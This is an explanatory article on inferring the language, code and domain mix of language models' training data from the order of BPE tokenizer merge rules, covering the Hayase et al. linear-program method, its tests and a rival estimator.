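# Inferring pretraining data mixtures from BPE tokenizer merge rules

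## Why the order of merge rules reveals the training mixture

Data mixture inference is the task of estimating what share of a hidden body of training text belongs to each of several categories, such as English, French, computer code or books. In 2024, Jonathan Hayase, Alisa Liu, Yejin Choi, Sewoong Oh and Noah A. Smith, of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, defined the task for large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. They also found a way to do it using the tokenizer, a small program that cuts text into pieces before the model reads it and that many developers publish as a file. Their preprint is titled *Data Mixture Inference: What do BPE Tokenizers Reveal about their Training Data?* NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, lists the paper under December 2024 as *Data Mixture Inference Attack: BPE Tokenizers Reveal Training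 Data Compositions*. In security research, an "attack" is any method that extracts information the owner did not intend to reveal.

The hidden text of most interest is the pretraining data, the large collection on which a language model first learns to predict what comes next. Its proportions strongly affect the finished model, and companies keep them secret partly because finding good ones takes experiments that few organisations can afford. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. One indicator is whether a company discloses the mix of languages in its training text, and another is whether it discloses the mix of domains, meaning kinds of source or subject. Both belong to a group of 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most 3 of those 34 points,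 and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let outsiders download their models, but they averaged only 30 out of 100 on the whole index.

Tokenizers are a different case, mostly for commercial reasons. A language model reads text as tokens, which range from a single byte to a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of about four English characters per token. Companies charge by the token, so customers who want to know the price of a request in advance need the tokenizer to count its tokens. OpenAI's developer guide still mentions tiktoken, the company's downloadable tokenizer library, for counting tokens in plain text, along with an online counting service that also handles images and files. Such a service returns only a number, so a company could offer one without publishing its tokenizer. Anthropic released the tokenizer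 that Claude 1 and Claude 2 apparently share but kept the one for Claude 3 closed. Developers who release a model for download have to release its tokenizer too, because nobody can run the model without it.

### How a tokenizer learns its merge list

Almost all current language models use a byte-pair encoding (BPE) tokenizer. BPE began in 1994 as a file compression algorithm, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to language processing in 2016. Before training the model, the developer trains the tokenizer by running the BPE algorithm over a body of text called the tokenizer training data.

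The algorithm starts with pretokenization, which splits the text into words or similar chunks. No later step can join pieces across a chunk boundary, so a tokenizer that splits at every space will never make "it is" into one token, however often the phrase occurs. The algorithm then breaks each chunk into bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter takes two, and a Hindi letter takes three. The 256 possible bytes form the starting vocabulary.

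The algorithm then counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the whole text and records the most frequent pair as a merge rule. It adds the joined piece to the vocabulary as a new token and replaces the pair with that token throughout the text. This changes which tokens are next to each other, so the algorithm updates its counts before picking the next pair. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, which took about 100,000 merges for GPT-3.5. The resulting merge list holds all the merge rules in the order the algorithm learned them.

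The merge list for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, shows why the recounting matters. Its first six merges join a space and "t", a space and "a", "h" and "e", "i" and "n", "r" and "e", and "o" and "n". The seventh joins " t" and "he" to form " the". That pair could not exist until the third merge had created "he". The next three steps merged pairs that were at least as common, and " t" and "he" became the most frequent pair only at the seventh step. The eighth merge joins "e" and "r", so "er" was no more common than " the" at the seventh step. Anyone can infer these facts about GPT-2's training text from the merge list without seeing the text itself.

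A developer can't shuffle the merge list before publishing it without damaging the tokenizer. To tokenize new text, the program splits it into bytes and applies the merge rules in their original order. A different order would split words into pieces the model was not trained on and prevent some tokens from ever being produced. Publishing only the vocabulary doesn't hide the merges either if the tokens are listed in the order they were created, because Hayase and colleagues point out that anyone can work out the merges from that list.

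Each merge therefore joins a pair of tokens that was, at that point, at least as frequent as every other pair in the text. The 52nd merge in the tokenizer of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, joins a semicolon to a line break, so no pair in the tokenizer's training text was more common after the first 51 merges. That combination hardly ever occurs in ordinary prose, but it closes most statements in languages such as Java or C. Hayase and colleagues take the merge as a sign that the text contained a substantial amount of code.

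Other early merges can be read the same way. The first 50 in Claude's published tokenizer include the steps that build "self", a word common in Python programs. GPT-4o's first 50 include one that forms the Cyrillic letter "а" and one that forms the opening bytes of many Georgian letters. But a reader can't work out proportions by eye. A semicolon in 52nd place shows that the text contained a good deal of code, but not whether code made up a fifth of it or two thirds.

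### The inference problem and its relatives

The investigator first chooses categories that do not overlap and that together should cover the training text. The share of category *i*, measured in bytes, is αᵢ; the shares are nonnegative and sum to one. The investigator has the merge list and, for each category, a reference sample of independently collected text of that kind, such as French web pages or Python files from a public code site. Data mixture inference estimates the shares from the merge list and these samples. The estimate describes the tokenizer's training data, whose proportions may differ from those of the pretraining data. Showing how closely the two agree requires separate evidence.

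Most earlier work on hidden training data focused on membership inference, the attempt to decide whether a particular document or dataset was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues introduced it in 2017 using "shadow models". The investigator trains imitations of the target, some with the item in question and some without, and checks which group the target resembles. Hayase and colleagues cite a survey in which many membership inference attacks on large language models did little better than chance once the training data had no duplicates. Even a successful attack would show only whether one item was present, which isn't enough to determine the overall share of, say, Hindi.

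Merge order is a poor guide to whether a particular dataset was in the training corpus. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training shadow tokenizers with and without a candidate dataset and comparing their merge orders with the target's. The orders were so similar either way that the test poorly separated datasets that were in the corpus from those that weren't. Checking which distinctive tokens were in the vocabulary, regardless of order, worked better. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) offers an explanation, using a deliberately simplified model of BPE in which a string becomes a token once its frequency passes a threshold. Common strings pass it whether or not any one dataset is present. A rare string may pass only because the candidate dataset supplied the missing occurrences,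 so its presence in the vocabulary is evidence that the dataset was included. Merge order depends mainly on the frequencies of the corpus as a whole, which is why it carries information about coarse composition but little about any single dataset.

Data mixture inference is closer to distribution inference, which Suri and Evans (2021) describe in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* as inferring statistical properties of a training set from access to a model trained on it. It fits that description but differs in procedure from earlier attacks of this type. According to Hayase and colleagues, all previous attacks relied on a meta-classifier. The investigator trains many models on datasets with known properties, then trains another classifier to recognise the property from the model. This worked on image classifiers and other fairly small systems. For a large language model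 it would mean paying for pretraining many times over, and nobody had attempted it for pretraining data.

An investigator doesn't need a classifier for a tokenizer, because BPE is a known algorithm. Hayase's doctoral dissertation, *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* (2026), contrasts this with model training, which is expensive and not reproducible, and whose details developers often keep private. BPE runs inexpensively on ordinary processors (around ten minutes for 10 gigabytes of text in the 2024 experiments), and its popular implementations always produce the same merge list from the same text. The investigator can therefore work backwards from each merge to the mixture proportions that would have produced it.

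### An invented example with four merges

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a developer trained a tokenizer on a mixture of Python code, with share α, and English prose, with share 1 − α. The investigator counts four pairs in a reference sample of each and converts the counts to rates per 1,000 bytes, since α is a share of bytes. Each pair's rate in the mixture is then the average of its Python and English rates, weighted by α and 1 − α.

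| Pair | English | Python | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| two spaces | 1 | 25 | 1 + 24α |
| space + t | 20 | 4 | 20 − 16α |
| four spaces (two double spaces joined) | 0 | 12 | 12α |
| h + e | 16 | 3 | 16 − 13α |

The published merge list reads: two spaces, space + t, four spaces, h + e.

The first merge joined two spaces, so that pair must have been at least as frequent as space + t. This means 1 + 24α ≥ 20 − 16α, which gives 40α ≥ 19, or α ≥ 0.475. Two spaces must also have been at least as frequent as h + e, but that requires only α ≥ 0.405, which the first bound already implies. The pair that makes four spaces was not yet a candidate, because the text contained no double-space tokens to join.

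The four-space indent was available by the second merge, but the algorithm chose space + t. So 20 − 16α ≥ 12α, and α can be at most 20/28, or 0.714. If the mixture had contained more Python than that, the indent would have been merged second. This is the only upper limit in the example, and it comes from a pair the algorithm didn't choose. The comparison with h + e holds for every possible α, so it doesn't narrow the range.

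At the third merge, four spaces had to be at least as frequent as h + e. So 12α ≥ 16 − 13α, which gives α ≥ 0.64 and replaces the weaker limit from the first merge. The fourth merge had no competitor left, so it adds no constraint. Python's share therefore lies between 0.64 and 0.714. For example, a share of 0.68 gives rates of 17.3, 9.1, 8.2 and 7.2 for the four pairs, in the order of the list.

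Other mixtures would have left other lists:

| Python share | Merge list |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | space + t, h + e, two spaces, four spaces |
| 0.50 | two spaces, space + t, h + e, four spaces |
| 0.68 | two spaces, space + t, four spaces, h + e |
| 0.80 | two spaces, four spaces, space + t, h + e |

All four lists contain the same four tokens, so knowing only which tokens exist is not enough to tell a text with 30 percent Python from one with 80 percent.

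The example is simplified because it holds the rates fixed. In real text, merging two spaces would also use up some of the spaces that stand before a "t", so the investigator has to apply each merge to the reference samples and recount the pairs before writing the next set of inequalities. A real merge list also yields far more inequalities, since each of its tens of thousands of merged pairs had to be at least as frequent as every other pair then in the text. Some of these inequalities will contradict one another because the reference samples never exactly match the developer's text, so Hayase and colleagues use a linear program to find the shares that violate them least.

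## The linear program and its accuracy on known mixtures

The four-merge example had one unknown share and a handful of comparisons. Hayase and colleagues write the same comparison for any number of categories. Let mₜ be the pair that the tokenizer merged at step t. Let cᵢ(p, t) be the rate of pair p in the reference sample for category i, after the investigator has applied the first t − 1 merges to that sample. Then, for every rival pair p,

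Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(mₜ, t) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p, t)

The left side of each inequality is the merged pair's rate in the whole mixture, and the right side is the rival pair's. The shares αᵢ are the only unknowns, because the rates they multiply come from counting. Each side is therefore a sum of shares multiplied by known numbers, which makes the inequality linear.

With perfect reference samples, the true shares would satisfy all of these inequalities. But some pairs among the millions of comparisons are nearly tied. For those pairs, a small error in the counts from a real sample can reverse an inequality and make it conflict with others.

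### Letting an inequality fail at a cost

Hayase and colleagues therefore add two kinds of violation variable, neither of which can be negative. There is one v(t) for each merge and one vₚ for each pair:

v(t) + vₚ + Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(mₜ, t) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p, t)

Large enough violation variables satisfy any inequality, so a solution always exists. The program finds the shares that minimize the total violation, which is the sum of all the v(t) and all the vₚ. This is a linear program because the quantity being minimized and the inequality constraints are all linear.

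The variable v(t) appears in every comparison at step t. It absorbs the error when the merged pair was more common in the developer's text than in the samples. For example, if the developer included Georgian but the investigator has no Georgian sample, a merge of two Georgian bytes would have a rate near zero in any mixture of the samples, and thousands of rival pairs would exceed it. A single large v(t) satisfies all of those comparisons. The variable vₚ appears in every comparison with the rival pair p, across all steps. It absorbs the opposite error, in which p is too common in the samples and so appears frequent enough to be merged long before the tokenizer merged it.

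The invented example shows the second case. Suppose the Python sample happens to contain more English comments, so "h" + "e" occurs 6 times per 1,000 bytes instead of 3. Its rate in the mixture is now 16 − 10α, where α is Python's share. The third merge was four spaces, so four spaces must be at least as frequent as "h" + "e" at that step, which requires 12α ≥ 16 − 10α, or α ≥ 0.727. The second merge was space + t, which by the same reasoning requires 20 − 16α ≥ 16 − 10α, or α ≤ 0.667, so no share satisfies both constraints.

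The least total violation is 2/7, at α = 5/7. At that share, space + t and four spaces both have a rate of 8.57, while h + e has 8.86. Because h + e is 2/7 too frequent at both the second and third merges, setting its pair variable to 2/7 satisfies both inequalities. A lower α would widen the gap at the third merge, and a higher one would widen it at the second. With only the per-merge variables, the program would need a separate correction for each merge, and the smallest total would be 4/11, at α = 0.727. With the pair variable, the estimate stays at 0.714, the top of the range that the original counts allowed, even though the count for one pair has doubled.

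### Solving a program of this size

A vocabulary of V tokens gives about V merge steps and up to V² rival pairs at each, so the number of inequalities grows as V³, reaching roughly 27 trillion for 30,000 tokens. Hayase and colleagues use only the first T merges, but even a modest T can leave millions of variables and tens of billions of inequalities, far too many to list explicitly.

Most of the inequalities never matter, because most pairs are too rare to outnumber the merged pair under any plausible mixture. The solver therefore starts with equal shares, sets all violation variables to zero and looks for inequalities that fail. It solves a small program containing only those inequalities, then checks the new shares against the full set. It adds any inequalities that now fail to the small program and repeats the process until none fail. The last solution is also optimal for the full program,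 because adding inequalities can only raise the minimum and this solution already satisfies all of them.

Two shortcuts make the repeated checking practical. First, a merge changes the counts only of pairs that overlap with it, usually a few hundred at most, so the investigator stores the full counts once and then records only the changes after each merge. Second, the checker keeps the pairs in a priority queue, a data structure that returns its largest item first, ordered by their rate in the proposed mixture minus vₚ. It takes pairs from the top and can stop at the first one that satisfies its inequality, because every remaining pair has a value no larger and so satisfies its own. It then updates the changed entries and moves on to the next merge.

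Checking 30,000 merges this way typically takes under ten seconds. Solving the whole program takes a few minutes for the tokenizers in the controlled tests and up to a day for commercial ones. Counting pairs beforehand takes between a minute and two hours. Hayase and colleagues ran everything on ordinary processors, using 16 to 32 at a time for the counting, and solved the programs with Gurobi, a commercial optimization package.

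### Accuracy when the answer is known

The linear program returns one set of shares with no margin of error. To test its accuracy, Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on known mixtures. For each setting, they trained 100 tokenizers, each on 10 gigabytes of text and with a vocabulary of at most 30,000 tokens, and drew the categories and their shares at random. They then gave the program a reference sample of up to 1 gigabyte per category, from the same source as the training text.

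The tests covered three kinds of mixture: natural languages, programming languages and domains. The 112 natural languages came from Oscar, a collection of web pages sorted by language. The 37 programming languages came from GitHub, a code-hosting site, and were identified by file extension. The five domains were code and four kinds of English text: web pages, books, Wikipedia and academic papers.

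Two simpler estimators that ignore how BPE works serve as baselines. The first measures the average number of bytes per token in each category, on the theory that a tokenizer best compresses the kind of data that was most common in its training. Because some languages are easier to compress than others, it divides this number by the same measurement for a tokenizer trained only on that category, then predicts the category's share from a fitted curve. The second assigns each token in the vocabulary to the category where it is most frequent and counts the tokens in each category.

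The paper scores an estimate by its mean squared error and reports the base-10 logarithm, averaged over the 100 tokenizers. Halving that number and raising 10 to that power gives a typical error as a fraction. For ten languages, the score of −7.66 becomes 0.00015, or 0.015 percentage points. The table converts the other scores the same way.

| Mixture | Random guess | Compression | Token counting | Linear program |
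|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 languages | 20 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 0.022 |
| 10 languages | 12 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 0.015 |
| 112 languages | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.014 |
| 5 programming languages | 20 | 5.4 | 11 | 0.059 |
| 10 programming languages | 12 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 0.071 |
| 5 domains | 20 | 14 | 15 | 1.3 |

*Typical error in percentage points.*

Random guessing seems to improve with more categories only because the shares get smaller. With 112 languages, the average share is 0.9 percentage points, and an error of 0.014 points is still small by comparison.

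The domain result is much weaker, although it matters most for interpreting later claims about books or web text. The typical error was 1.3 points, about a tenth of the simpler estimators' error, but it varied a good deal between tokenizers. One standard deviation either side of the average score corresponds to errors of roughly 0.5 to 4 points.

Domains are harder because the program relies on differences in pair frequency. French and Turkish share few common words, but programming languages share indents, brackets and English variable names, and an English book uses largely the same words as an English web page. Similarity makes the estimate more sensitive to counting errors. In the invented example, comparing two spaces with space + t gave 40α ≥ 19, so a counting error of 1 on the right-hand side would move the limit on α by 1/40, or 2.5 points. If Python and English had been more alike,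 and the inequality had begun with 4α, the same error would have moved the limit by 25 points.

The error fell for all three kinds of mixture as the samples of reference text grew from 1 megabyte to 10 gigabytes. Using more of the merge list helped mainly when there were many categories, because it takes more inequalities to determine more unknown shares.

These conditions are nearly ideal, because the investigator knows every category and samples each from the same collection that the tokenizer's text came from. For 51 of the 112 languages, Oscar holds less than a gigabyte, so the reference sample was apparently all of Oscar's text in that language, including whatever the tokenizer had seen. The results for languages show that the method can recover the mixture from the merge rules almost exactly when the counts are right, but an investigator of a commercial tokenizer has to guess what kind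 of web pages, books or code the developer used.

### Unrepresentative samples and missing categories

To test how much a poor guess about the training data reduces accuracy, Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia articles in the same languages. The log10 mean squared error rose from −7.66 to −3.53, which means the typical error rose from 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points, even though the languages were as distinct as before.

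The paper describes this result as 100 times better than random, and Hayase repeats the figure in his dissertation. But the paper's table gives a random score of −1.84 for ten categories, which makes the squared error about 50 times smaller than random. The larger figure may come from the random score for five categories, −1.39, which the paper also quotes for another test with ten languages. In percentage points, the error is about seven times smaller than random, 1.7 against 12. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish a language with a fifth of the text from one with a tenth, but too large to put much confidence in a reported share of 1 or 2 percent.

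Collecting more text does not fix the problem. In this test, the error fell at first as the Wikipedia samples grew, then rose again. A larger sample measures Wikipedia's text more precisely, but this helps little if the tokenizer was trained on different text.

The second test measured accuracy when the investigator had failed to consider some categories. Hayase and colleagues took the mixtures of 112 languages, withheld between 1 and 50 languages from the linear program, and measured the error on the rest. The withheld languages made up from about 0.01% to more than 10% of the text. The error grew with their share but always stayed well below that of random guessing.

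Some of that growth is unavoidable because the estimated shares must still add up to one. If 50 missing languages held a tenth of the text, the other 62 would receive ten percentage points too many in total, or 0.16 points each on average. That is more than ten times the usual error for 112 languages. The test also spread the missing text over randomly chosen languages and did not include a single large omission that closely resembles an included category, such as a body of English text unlike any of the English samples. The program could account for much of that text by raising the share of the most similar category, and the violation variables might stay small.

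### A rival method based on token numbers

*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, August 2026), from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, uses a different method and reports lower errors than the linear program. The method, Quantile-Guided Density Estimation (QGDE), aims to estimate the frequency of every token in the hidden text. It starts from the token's ID, which is its number in the vocabulary. BPE creates common tokens first, so a low ID generally means a frequent token.

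The investigator trains a tokenizer on known text and plots each token's frequency against its ID on logarithmic scales. The points form a downward-sloping band, and Zhang and colleagues found a similar shape for English, French, Japanese, Chinese, code and mathematics. QGDE draws several straight lines through the band at different heights. To estimate the frequency of a token in the target tokenizer, it takes the frequency on each line at that token's ID and averages these values, giving more weight to lines with many known tokens nearby. The estimate depends only on the ID, so tokens with neighbouring IDs get almost the same frequency whatever text they represent.

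QGDE then estimates the shares of languages or domains by splitting each token's estimated frequency among the categories, according to how often the token occurs in known text of each kind, and adding up the results for each category. Zhang and colleagues compared these estimates with the linear program's in three settings: equal mixtures of four languages, equal mixtures of four domains, and the tokenizer of SmolLM, a small language model with published training data.

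| Setting | Linear program | QGDE |
|---|---|---|
| Four languages | 9.09% | 3.1–3.3% |
| Four domains | 15.14% | 5.3–5.5% |
| SmolLM | 9.11% | 5.9–6.1% |

*Mean relative error as Zhang and colleagues report it. The QGDE ranges cover different mixtures of known text and, for languages and domains, are averages over different numbers of lines.*

These figures are on a different scale from the percentage points above, and the paper gives no formula for them. If the error is a fraction of the true share, then for a true share of 25 percent, an error of 9.09 percent is 2.3 percentage points, and 15.14 percent is 3.8. However, the table for another model, Pythia, calls the measure a "mean relative log-ratio error", which suggests that it is based on logarithms of the shares. In that case, the two errors would be nearer 3 and 5 points. The difference matters more for single tokens. If QGDE's 4.9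 percent error on Pythia is a log error, the estimate for a token that makes up one hundred-thousandth of the text is off by a factor of about 1.8.

The linear program did far worse on languages in Zhang and colleagues' tests than in its original tests, where the typical error for five languages was 0.022 points. The most likely reason is that the samples didn't match. Zhang and colleagues deliberately took their known text from different collections than the target text. For languages, they used mC4 as the known text and Oscar as the target, both multilingual web collections. For one of the domains, they used Wikipedia as the known text and a collection of books as the target. If the linear program was given the same known text, errors of two to five points are about what we would expect from the Wikipedia test.

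Neither the paper nor its appendices state which reference samples the linear program used. The paper calls the program "source-independent", apparently because its result stays the same when the mixture used to fit QGDE's lines changes. The program still needs a sample of each category, and its accuracy depends heavily on which sample is used. Without knowing the samples, readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the samples.

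The equal mixtures are also a problem because an estimator that ignored the tokenizer and always answered 25 percent for each category would have had no error. QGDE tends toward equal shares too when its known texts are of similar size, since it then splits a token common to all four categories about evenly. Its category errors were nearly the same whether its lines came from English alone or from a balanced mixture, so the accuracy of the token estimates seems to have had little effect on them. Hayase and colleagues drew their test shares at random, which rules out this advantage.

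SmolLM is the fairer test because its mixture is lopsided: 87.30 percent educational web pages, 11.11 percent Cosmopedia-v2, and 1.59 percent Python. QGDE again had the lower error, with stand-ins for all three components. However, the tokenizer's true mixture is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues scored both methods against the published proportions of the model's training corpus, although a footnote in their paper acknowledges that a tokenizer's training text may differ from the pretraining data. If SmolLM's developers trained the tokenizer on a different mixture, a method that recovered that mixture perfectly would still show an error.

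## What the published tokenizers of GPT, Llama and other models show

Hayase and colleagues ran the linear program on ten tokenizers released with language models between 2019 and 2024. They divided possible training text into 116 categories: 111 languages other than English, four kinds of English text (web pages, books, academic papers and Wikipedia), and code. Code is a single category because some file types, such as Markdown, are almost entirely English, and because the researchers expected developers to take programming languages in roughly GitHub's proportions. The reference samples came from the same collections as in the controlled tests. The program used the first 30,000 merges of each list, which is a small part of the longest lists, since GPT-4o's tokenizer has about 200,000 tokens and Gemma's has 256,000.

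| Tokenizer | English | Other languages | Code | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.5 | 3.2 | 62.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 39.0 | 32.8 | 7.4 |
| Llama | 49.1 | 31.7 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 21.3 | 48.5 | 30.2 | 8.5 |
| Mistral | 57.6 | 16.6 | 25.8 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 35.0 | 46.6 | 18.3 | 9.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 82.0 | 2.7 | 15.2 | 26.3 |
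| Gemma | 45.7 | 28.4 | 25.9 | 12.8 |
| Claude (early public tokenizer) | 38.8 | 3.7 | 57.5 | 17.4 |

*Estimated shares of the tokenizer training data, in percent of bytes. The English column includes books. Rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.*

These estimates date from 2024 and cover tokenizers of that time, and their decimals overstate their precision. In the controlled tests, reference samples from the wrong kind of source alone caused a typical error of 1.7 percentage points.

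### Estimates that fit the disclosures

Most of the language estimates agree with what the developers had announced. OpenAI filtered WebText, GPT-2's training data, to keep only English, and the estimate is 99.1 percent English. Mistral said its models handle English, French, Italian, German and Spanish, and these are the five largest languages in the estimate for its first tokenizer. It advertised the later Mistral Nemo as a model for all languages, and the estimated non-English share for that model is higher, at 46.6 percent, led by French at 6.3 percent and Arabic at 4.8 percent.

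OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-4o, which it presented as more multilingual than its predecessors. The estimated non-English share rose from 3.2 percent for GPT-3.5 to 39.0 percent for GPT-4o. French is the largest at 2.9 percent, followed by Russian and Spanish at 2.8 percent each, and 68 languages have at least 0.1 percent each. The estimated share of code fell to 32.8 percent, about half that of GPT-3.5.

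The estimate that code made up 62.6 percent of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer fits the little that outsiders knew. OpenAI had trained the first model of that family, code-davinci-002, on both text and code. But GPT-3.5's own training data may have contained a different share of code, because a developer who wants programs to take up fewer tokens has a reason to give code extra weight when training the tokenizer. The same caution applies to the estimate of 57.5 percent code for Claude's early tokenizer, and Anthropic had disclosed almost nothing to compare it with.

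For Meta's first Llama model, the estimate from the tokenizer is more accurate about which languages were used than about how much of each. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) reports using Wikipedia in 20 languages, all written in Latin or Cyrillic script. Those languages and code make up 95.7 percent of the estimated mixture, while Chinese, Arabic and Hindi are each estimated at 0.0 percent.

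The smallest shares are less reliable. Croatian and Hungarian are on Meta's list, but both are estimated at 0.0 percent, while Low German, which isn't on the list, is estimated at 0.6 percent. The program may have counted Croatian as Serbian and some German as Low German, since these pairs are closely related. Hungarian has no close relative among the categories, yet its estimate is at most 0.2 percent for all ten tokenizers. That looks more like a problem with the Hungarian sample than a choice every developer made.

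### Cleaning up the merge lists

Several published merge lists contained rules that BPE had never learned. Llama, Mistral and Gemma use SentencePiece, a tokenizer library with its own file format. A widely used Hugging Face tool converts these files into merge lists by finding every pair of tokens that joins into another token and sorting the results by token number. This creates several rules for the same token. For example, the token " the" can come from a space and "the", from " t" and "he", or from " th" and "e", but the tokenizer only uses one of these rules.

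The extra rules would add false constraints to the linear program. Once " t" and "he" have merged throughout the text, the other two pairs no longer occur, yet a rule for either one would require it to be at least as frequent as every other pair. Hayase and colleagues therefore kept only the earliest rule that produces each token.

Hayase and colleagues also removed Gemma's first 1,395 merges, which join only line breaks, tabs and spaces. The order of these merges doesn't match the token numbers, and Google's developers had apparently inserted them by hand. Using them to estimate frequencies would wrongly suggest that the text was largely blank space. The other SentencePiece tokenizers have similar rules at the end of the list, beyond the first 30,000 merges.

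SentencePiece starts from characters instead of bytes. Its starting vocabulary contains enough characters to cover a chosen fraction of the text, usually about 99.95 percent, and it encodes the rest as bytes. Hayase and colleagues trained 100 such tokenizers on mixtures of ten languages and used the first 3,000 merges of each to estimate its mixture. The log10 mean squared error was −4.09, compared with −7.65 for byte-level tokenizers. These correspond to root-mean-square errors of about 0.9 and 0.015 percentage points.

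They explain that a writing system with thousands of characters spreads its text over many different pairs, so each pair is rarer and is merged later. As a result, languages such as Chinese are underrepresented among the early merges. The estimate of 0.0 percent Chinese for Llama is therefore weaker evidence that the language was absent than the same figure is for Arabic, which has a small alphabet.

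Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by adding 27,744 merges to the 100,000 in GPT-3.5's tokenizer. Only the added merges carry information about Meta's text, so the estimate of 48.5 percent non-English text and 30.2 percent code is based on those alone. Many of the first 50 additions build pieces of Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian words, which supports the conclusion that Meta mainly wanted to add languages.

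The exact proportions are less certain, because the inequalities hold only if Meta continued BPE from OpenAI's last rule. In his dissertation, Hayase notes that BPE training did not directly produce Llama 3's list. Some of its tokens can't be reached by applying the merges, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary BPE run. Meta may have learned new tokens in a separate run and appended those that OpenAI's list lacked. In that case, the order of the added merges reflects counts from text that had been merged differently, so the program compares the wrong counts. Hayase gives a procedure for turning such a list into an orderly one that splits text identically, but it can't recover the frequencies behind the original order.

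### A check against the Pile

GPT-NeoX, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, provides the best test of the English categories. Black, Biderman and colleagues trained its tokenizer on the Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets (*GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022). *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists each dataset's size and its weight after repeating the higher-quality ones up to three times. Black and colleagues don't say whether the tokenizer's training text included these repetitions, so the table shows both versions.

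| Category | Inferred | Pile with repetition | Pile without repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 43.7 | 28.1 | 35.1 |
| Books | 26.3 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Academic papers | 12.0 | 27.1 | 20.6 |
| Code | 15.2 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Wikipedia | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Everything else | 2.7 | 20.7 | 17.6 |

*Percent of bytes. Web pages are Pile-CC and OpenWebText2. Academic papers are the arXiv, PubMed, PhilPapers and NIH datasets. In the inferred column, "everything else" is text in other languages.*

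Hayase and colleagues call their result "generally consistent" with the Pile, but note that their domains don't map neatly onto its datasets. The estimates for web pages, academic papers and code are closer to the version of the Pile without repetition. The estimate for books is nearly twice the documented share and isn't close to either version.

The categories probably explain much of the error. About a fifth of the Pile consists of court opinions, patents, questions and answers, subtitles and other text that has no category of its own, so the program had to assign it to the categories available. The academic sample consisted of arXiv papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language full of commands. Most of the Pile's academic text is biomedical writing from PubMed, which may look more like a book or a web page than like a LaTeX file. The book sample was a good match because it included Books3,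 the largest book dataset in the Pile, so the excess probably came from other prose that resembles books.

This casts doubt on one of the paper's more surprising findings, that all ten tokenizers learned from text with 7 to 26 percent books. The estimate for GPT-2 is 15.4 percent, although OpenAI did not deliberately include books in WebText. OpenAI found some book text there, and Hayase and colleagues suggest there may have been more than OpenAI realised. But it is also possible that the articles Reddit users linked to resemble books more than ordinary web pages do.

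### Why Llama's estimate differs from its reported data

The inferred mixture differs most from the published one for the first Llama. Touvron and colleagues list the share of each source in the model's pretraining data. Most of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and C4, a filtered collection made from the same archive.

| Category | Reported pretraining data | Inferred tokenizer data |
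|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 82.0 | 11.3 |
| Books | 4.5 | 23.1 |
| Code | 4.5 | 19.2 |
| Academic papers | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Wikipedia | 4.5 (20 languages) | 6.7 (English only) |
| Other languages | within Wikipedia | 31.7 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2.0 | no category |

*Percent of each mixture.*

Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture from the model, mainly books, because books use more standard vocabulary. Alternatively, the tokenizer may have been trained on the pretraining mixture, and the program misclassified web pages as books.

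The second kind of error occurred in the Pile comparison, where the estimate for books was about 11 points too high. An error of that size would account for more than half of Llama's 18.6-point excess. But confusing one kind of English with another can't change the total for English, which is only 49.1 percent in the estimate. Meta filtered its web pages to keep English, and Wikipedia was its only source chosen for many languages, so other languages can hardly have exceeded 5 percent of the pretraining data, yet the estimate for them is 31.7 percent. The program separates languages better than it separates anything else, and neither character-level tokenizers nor mismatched samples produced errors nearly that large in the controlled tests.

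The reference samples for English and code should also have suited Llama unusually well because they came from RedPajama, an open reproduction of its pretraining data. Of Llama's reported data sources, only Stack Exchange has no category. The samples for other languages came from Oscar's web pages, which match Meta's Wikipedia text less closely. But if Meta had trained the tokenizer on its pretraining mixture, those languages would have been a small part of it, and conditions would have been close to those of the controlled test on English domains, where the typical error was 1.3 points.

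The weights Meta gave its sources don't explain the gap either. By file size alone, books were about 2 percent of Meta's collection and web pages about 86 percent, which is even further from the estimate.

A different tokenizer mixture is therefore the much more likely explanation, though "mainly books" overstates the share of books, because other languages and code make up half of the estimate and books less than a quarter. A sample that drew more evenly on Meta's sources would fit the estimate better. Wikipedia could then have supplied both its 6.7 percent of English and most of the 31.7 percent in other languages.

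Developers seem to have trained SentencePiece tokenizers on fairly small samples. About halfway down these merge lists, the merges start to form groups ordered by length. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to how SentencePiece breaks ties between equally frequent pairs. Such ties would be rare that early in the list if the tokenizer had been trained on several terabytes of text. A small sample can still have the same proportions as the full collection, but the developer could change them when drawing it.

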